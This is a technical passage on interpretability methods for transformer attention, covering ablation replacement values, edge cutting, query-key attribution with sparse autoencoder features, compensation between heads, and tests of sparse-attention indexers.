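$$s\approx\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot\big(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{altered}}\big)$$

Here $h$ is what one component passes to another along the edge. The estimate treats the model as linear, so it is best for finding candidates to test properly. In models with an indexer, it also misses the effect of changing which tokens are selected. A small change in an index score has no effect until a token crosses the cut-off, when the output jumps, and a gradient does not capture that jump.

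### What to put in place of the removed part

Disabling a component means replacing its output with another value. Suppose the head at "because" outputs a single number, which is 6 on the clean input, 4 on the altered input and 5 on average over many texts.

| Replacement | New output | Change | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | whether the model needs any output from the head |
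| Mean over many texts | 5 | −1 | whether it needs what is particular to this text |
| Output on the altered input | 4 | −2 | whether it needs what differs between the two sentences |

Setting the head's output to zero is the most drastic choice here. Later layers have always received something near 5 from this head, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to cups and boys. A large effect then shows that the model depends on the head's usual output, which is weak evidence for a particular mechanism.

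Replacing a head's output with its mean disrupts the model less but can also be unnatural. If a head writes 1 in half of the texts and −1 in the others, its mean is 0, a value it never produces. A mean over all positions also erases information about position, which may matter in a model whose heads depend on distance. Taking a separate mean for each position avoids this.

The altered input supplies a realistic replacement value, and Barez and colleagues describe it as the usual choice. However, it tests only what differs between the inputs. Both sentences call for a pronoun, so a head whose output indicates that a pronoun comes next has the same output in both and appears to have no effect. The replacement also adds evidence for "he" while removing evidence for "it", so part of the effect comes from the added evidence.

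For a proposed mechanism this specific, the best replacement to try first is the value from the altered input, with the mean value as a check. If only replacement with zero produces an effect, the investigator should doubt the mechanism.

### Cutting one edge

To remove the edge from "fell" to "cup" in the six-token map, one can set its weight of 0.49 to zero and leave the others at 0.18 and 0.33. One can also rescale those two so that they sum to 1, which gives about 0.35 and 0.65. If $o$ is the head's original output, $\alpha$ the weight of the removed edge and $v$ the value vector of its token, the new outputs are

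$$o_{\text{cut}}=o-\alpha v,\qquad o_{\text{rescaled}}=o+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(o-v)$$

The first formula subtracts what the token contributed. The second changes the output only as far as the token's value vector differs from the head's output. If all the tokens have the same value vector, cutting one without rescaling shrinks the output, while cutting it with rescaling leaves the output unchanged.

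The factor $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is 0.96 for "cup" but 9 for a sink with weight 0.9. The damage from rescaling after removing a sink may therefore have little to do with what the sink contained.

The architecture is a good guide to whether to rescale the remaining weights after a cut. In the models retrained by Draye and colleagues, a shut gate never causes rescaling, so cutting without rescaling reproduces a situation that occurred in training. In Lai and colleagues' MiniMax design, the weights of the selected tokens always sum to 1, so rescaling is the natural choice.

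One can also avoid the question by leaving every weight as it is and replacing only the value vector that "cup" supplies to this head with the one from the altered input. The head then attends to the same positions with the same weights but receives different content from "cup".

### Why a head reads a token and what it moves

This last intervention changes one of an attention head's two computations. The query-key computation determines how much one token attends to another, and the value-output computation determines what information moves between them. An investigator can test each computation separately.

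Suppose that in "The cup fell because", the head at "because" selects the subject by its grammatical role and carries information about what kind of thing it is. Replacing the value at position 2 with the one from "The boy fell because" should then push the model towards "he". Replacing only the key should do almost nothing, since "cup" and "boy" are both subjects and the head would still attend to position 2. If the head instead selected inanimate objects, replacing the key would reduce its attention to that position, even though the original attention map would look the same under either mechanism.

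Such tests need a hypothesis about what the head responds to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding one, developed at Anthropic and applied to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier attribution graphs treated attention weights as fixed, so they could show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to the first word.

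The method first breaks up the vectors between layers with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few active features. Before softmax, a head's score is a product of the vector at the reading token, $x_q$, and the vector at the token it reads, $x_k$. With each vector written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{m,n}a_m b_n\,\big(u_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,w_n\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

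$W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The vectors $u_m$ and $w_n$ are the directions of the features active at the two tokens, and $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the features' strengths. Each term is the amount one pair of features adds to or subtracts from the score.

In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and Haiku continues with "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute strongly to the relevant scores, while combining a feature from one pair with a feature from the other contributes little. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

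| Feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature: follows "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The total score is 5.3, and the attention map shows only the resulting weight. A head can attend to a token for two separate reasons, and removing the "Mary" feature from the query would still leave a score of 2.2. Intervening on one of them may therefore have little effect, even if it is a correct explanation.

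The second part of the method measures what the head moves. For a feature $s$ at one position and a feature $t$ at another in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ to the link between them, its "head loading", is

$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}O_h V_h\,v_s\big)\cdot\alpha_h$$

$V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the source and target features, and $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight between their positions. The loading is large only if the head attends to the source position and its matrices map the source feature to the target feature. Features are needed at every layer because information could otherwise pass through several heads in a row, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

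In the simplest case, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads with the largest loadings appear to attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Other heads have already added information about the preceding word, "Aunt", at the first "Sally", as in the induction mechanism.

Kamath and colleagues tested this account by turning down the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only in the key computation of the chosen heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. This is a strong test of why the heads read "Sally", because the values were unchanged and all the content was still available to move.

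They also studied the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which Haiku should complete with a word for "large". Turning down the "opposite" features in the queries made the model suggest words close to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". In the retrained GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues, features for opposition contributed to the keys rather than the queries. Two models can evidently give similar answers to similar prompts while directing their attention differently.

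The method explains attention scores better than attention weights. Because of softmax, a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to a token mainly because the others scored low. Finding such cases still takes manual inspection. Rotary encoding also makes the product of query and key depend on the distance between tokens, which the features alone do not capture. A label such as "head that finds names of aunts" may apply only to the prompts used to choose it. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread about HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads, warns that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset.

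In the sparse models retrained by Draye and colleagues, the gate and the softmax use the same dot product, so one breakdown into pairs of features covers both. A model with an indexer needs a second breakdown, because the indexer has its own queries and keys. The method should also work for the dot product inside each head of DeepSeek's indexer, but the ReLU that follows sets negative scores to zero, so the indexer's total score is not a sum over feature pairs.

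### When later heads compensate

To change Haiku's answer about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to, which researchers call the "hydra" effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which supports this explanation. They leave a closer study of the effect to future work.

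Suppose head A contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.0, a later head B contributes 0.2, and the rest of the model contributes 0.8. If removing A causes B's contribution to rise to 1.5, the difference falls only to 2.3. If the investigator removes A while holding B at its original output, the difference falls to 1.0.

Both results are correct. The first measures how much the whole model depends on A, which is needed to predict what happens when the head is missing. The second measures how much A contributed in the original run, which is needed to find a mechanism. However, the frozen run combines internal states that might never occur together.

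Compensation also affects the ranking of components. If two heads can each do the same job, removing either one alone may barely change the model's output, and a method that scores heads one at a time would then discard both. Removing likely substitutes together addresses this, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of heads.

### Necessary and sufficient

The 90 percent score in the first example measures how sufficient the circuit is, because the outputs of all other components came from the altered input. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the investigator replaces its outputs with those from the altered input and leaves the rest of the model intact. If this lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.8, the model has lost 1.2 of the 4.0 points that separate the two inputs, or 30 percent.

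A circuit with these two scores can produce most of the behavior by itself, but other parts of the model can produce most of it without the circuit. Calling the circuit "the" mechanism would be wrong, even though its first score is high. The opposite result, where a component is necessary but not sufficient, is common in a chain of steps. For example, an induction head needs a previous-token head, so both can be necessary and neither is sufficient by itself.

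According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. They attribute much of the difficulty of finding a circuit that meets all three criteria to redundant paths. They also recommend testing whether the effect of an intervention is specific, because if removing a circuit for pronouns also ruins arithmetic, the removal may have damaged the model in general.

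### Removing a branch before or after training

Hu and colleagues' ablations of Native Sparse Attention show how much these distinctions matter. The table compares 340-million-parameter models trained without a branch to the full model with that branch removed after training. It gives the average score on common-sense tests and the success rates for finding a pass-key or a long random identifier in a 2,000-token text.

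| | Common sense | Pass-key | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 43.80 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Trained without the window branch | 43.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Window branch removed afterwards | 31.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained without the selected branch | 43.49 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| Selected branch removed afterwards | 41.23 | 23.6 | 3.2 |

Hu and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that window attention mainly affects common-sense reasoning. Without its window, the model's average on the seven common-sense tests dropped to 31.25. Six of those tests offer two or four answers, and the other asks for a missing word, so guessing on the six and failing the seventh would give an average of about 32. The model had lost all ability, including retrieval, so the damage was not specific to common sense.

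Removing a branch after training is a form of zero replacement. The later layers have learned to work with the window branch and now receive nothing from it, so the experiment shows what that particular model depends on. A model trained without the branch never learns to depend on it, and its other branches can take over some of the work, as happened when selected attention became local. Testing such a model therefore shows what training can achieve without the branch.

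On the identifier task, removing the selected branch lowers the score by 76 points, from 79.2 to 3.2, while a model trained without the branch scores only about 48 points below the full model. Presumably the model trained without it learned to get more from the compressed summaries, which the full model had little need to use for this task. Neither figure measures the branch's contribution in the intact model, because compensation makes both ambiguous, just as it does when a head is removed.

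Either way, retrieval gets much worse. Small differences, such as 43.80 versus 43.49, could be due to chance, since the table has only one model of each kind. Replacing the window branch's output with the mean, or briefly training the damaged model, would help show how much of the collapse comes from unfamiliar input.

Lai and colleagues' comparison of learned selection with a fixed window using equal compute, mentioned earlier, is an experiment of the second kind. The window model is a version of their 10-billion-parameter pilot model trained without an indexer, so every query reads the first block and the most recent tokens. It performed worse than the model with learned selection throughout training, so further training did not make up for the missing selection.

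The two models may differ in more than how they choose tokens, although Lai and colleagues say that this is the only difference. Earlier in the same series of experiments, they gave the indexer its own attention output, which feeds into the layer's result, and they say they kept this set-up for the remaining pilot experiments. The window model has no indexer and so lacks this output. They found that removing the output reduced the pilot model's ability on short texts, so some of the indexer model's advantage could come from the output and not from the selected tokens. The effect may be small, because performance hardly changed when they later dropped the output from the full-scale design, after adding a warm-up for the indexer.

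The comparison also doesn't show that the indexer's particular choices matter. A third model that reads the first block, a smaller window and some random distant blocks would separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of reading distant blocks at all. Because the window model was trained without selection from the start, the result also doesn't show how changing one selection would affect a finished MiniMax model.

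### Forcing a token into or out of an indexer's selection

Changing a single selection is technically simple. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the main attention receives only the tokens with the highest index scores. Setting a token's index score to minus infinity excludes the token, and setting the score to a very high number forces the token in.

If the model still selects 2,048 tokens, forcing one out admits the token ranked 2,049th, and forcing one in removes the token ranked 2,048th. The investigator can avoid this second change by running the main attention on 2,047 tokens after a removal or 2,049 after an addition. Comparing the results with those from 2,048 tokens shows whether the second change mattered, which is unlikely but possible for a token near the cut-off.

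The change also affects more than one head. In DeepSeek-V3.2, it applies to all 128 heads of the layer. In the larger model of Lai and colleagues, it applies to a whole block and to a group of 16 heads. Testing a single head requires leaving the selection unchanged and cutting the edge in that head's weight map.

Forcing a token out in one layer leaves it available in the others, and later tokens may already hold its information. A thorough test keeps it out in every layer and for every token of the question and the answer. Forcing a token in may have little effect, because the main attention may still give it almost no weight.

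Apparently, no published experiment has forced individual tokens into or out of a deployed model's selection and measured the effect on its answer, although a paper about efficiency could include one in its appendix. The existing evidence is mostly observational, including two studies that examined indexers without changing which tokens they selected. Zan and colleagues showed that LongCat's indexer favours the line with the answer, and *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* measured how closely DeepSeek's indexer agrees with the main attention.

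*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* comes closest to such a test. It hides whole segments of text from Gemma and Qwen models to save computation, acting on the layers that normally read the whole text rather than on an indexer. At each step of its reasoning, the model outputs whether to use the whole text, particular segments of about 2,000 tokens, or none of it, and the software hides the rest. Gemma-4-31B averaged 86.5 percent on 15 long-context tasks with an ordinary prompt, 87.0 percent with the special prompt but nothing hidden, and 85.1 percent with segments hidden.

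The middle figure is a useful control because it separates the effect of hiding text from the effect of the new prompt. Hiding text lowered the score by 1.9 points, even though the model attended to only about 49 percent of the earlier tokens. But the model selected which text to hide, so the small loss does not show that an arbitrary segment is dispensable, let alone an individual token.

LongCat's key-value task would suit a direct test. One could exclude the answer line's tokens from the selection for the question and the answer and, as a control, exclude the same number of tokens with the same total weight from other lines. If only the first change makes the model give a wrong value, selecting the answer line is necessary for the answer. If neither does, the information may have reached the question through the tokens just after the answer line, whose recent windows include that line.

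The reverse test uses longer inputs where the indexer misses the line and the model fails. If adding the line to the selected tokens restores the correct answer, the indexer caused the failure. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the main attention may have had little training on tokens that the indexer normally leaves out.
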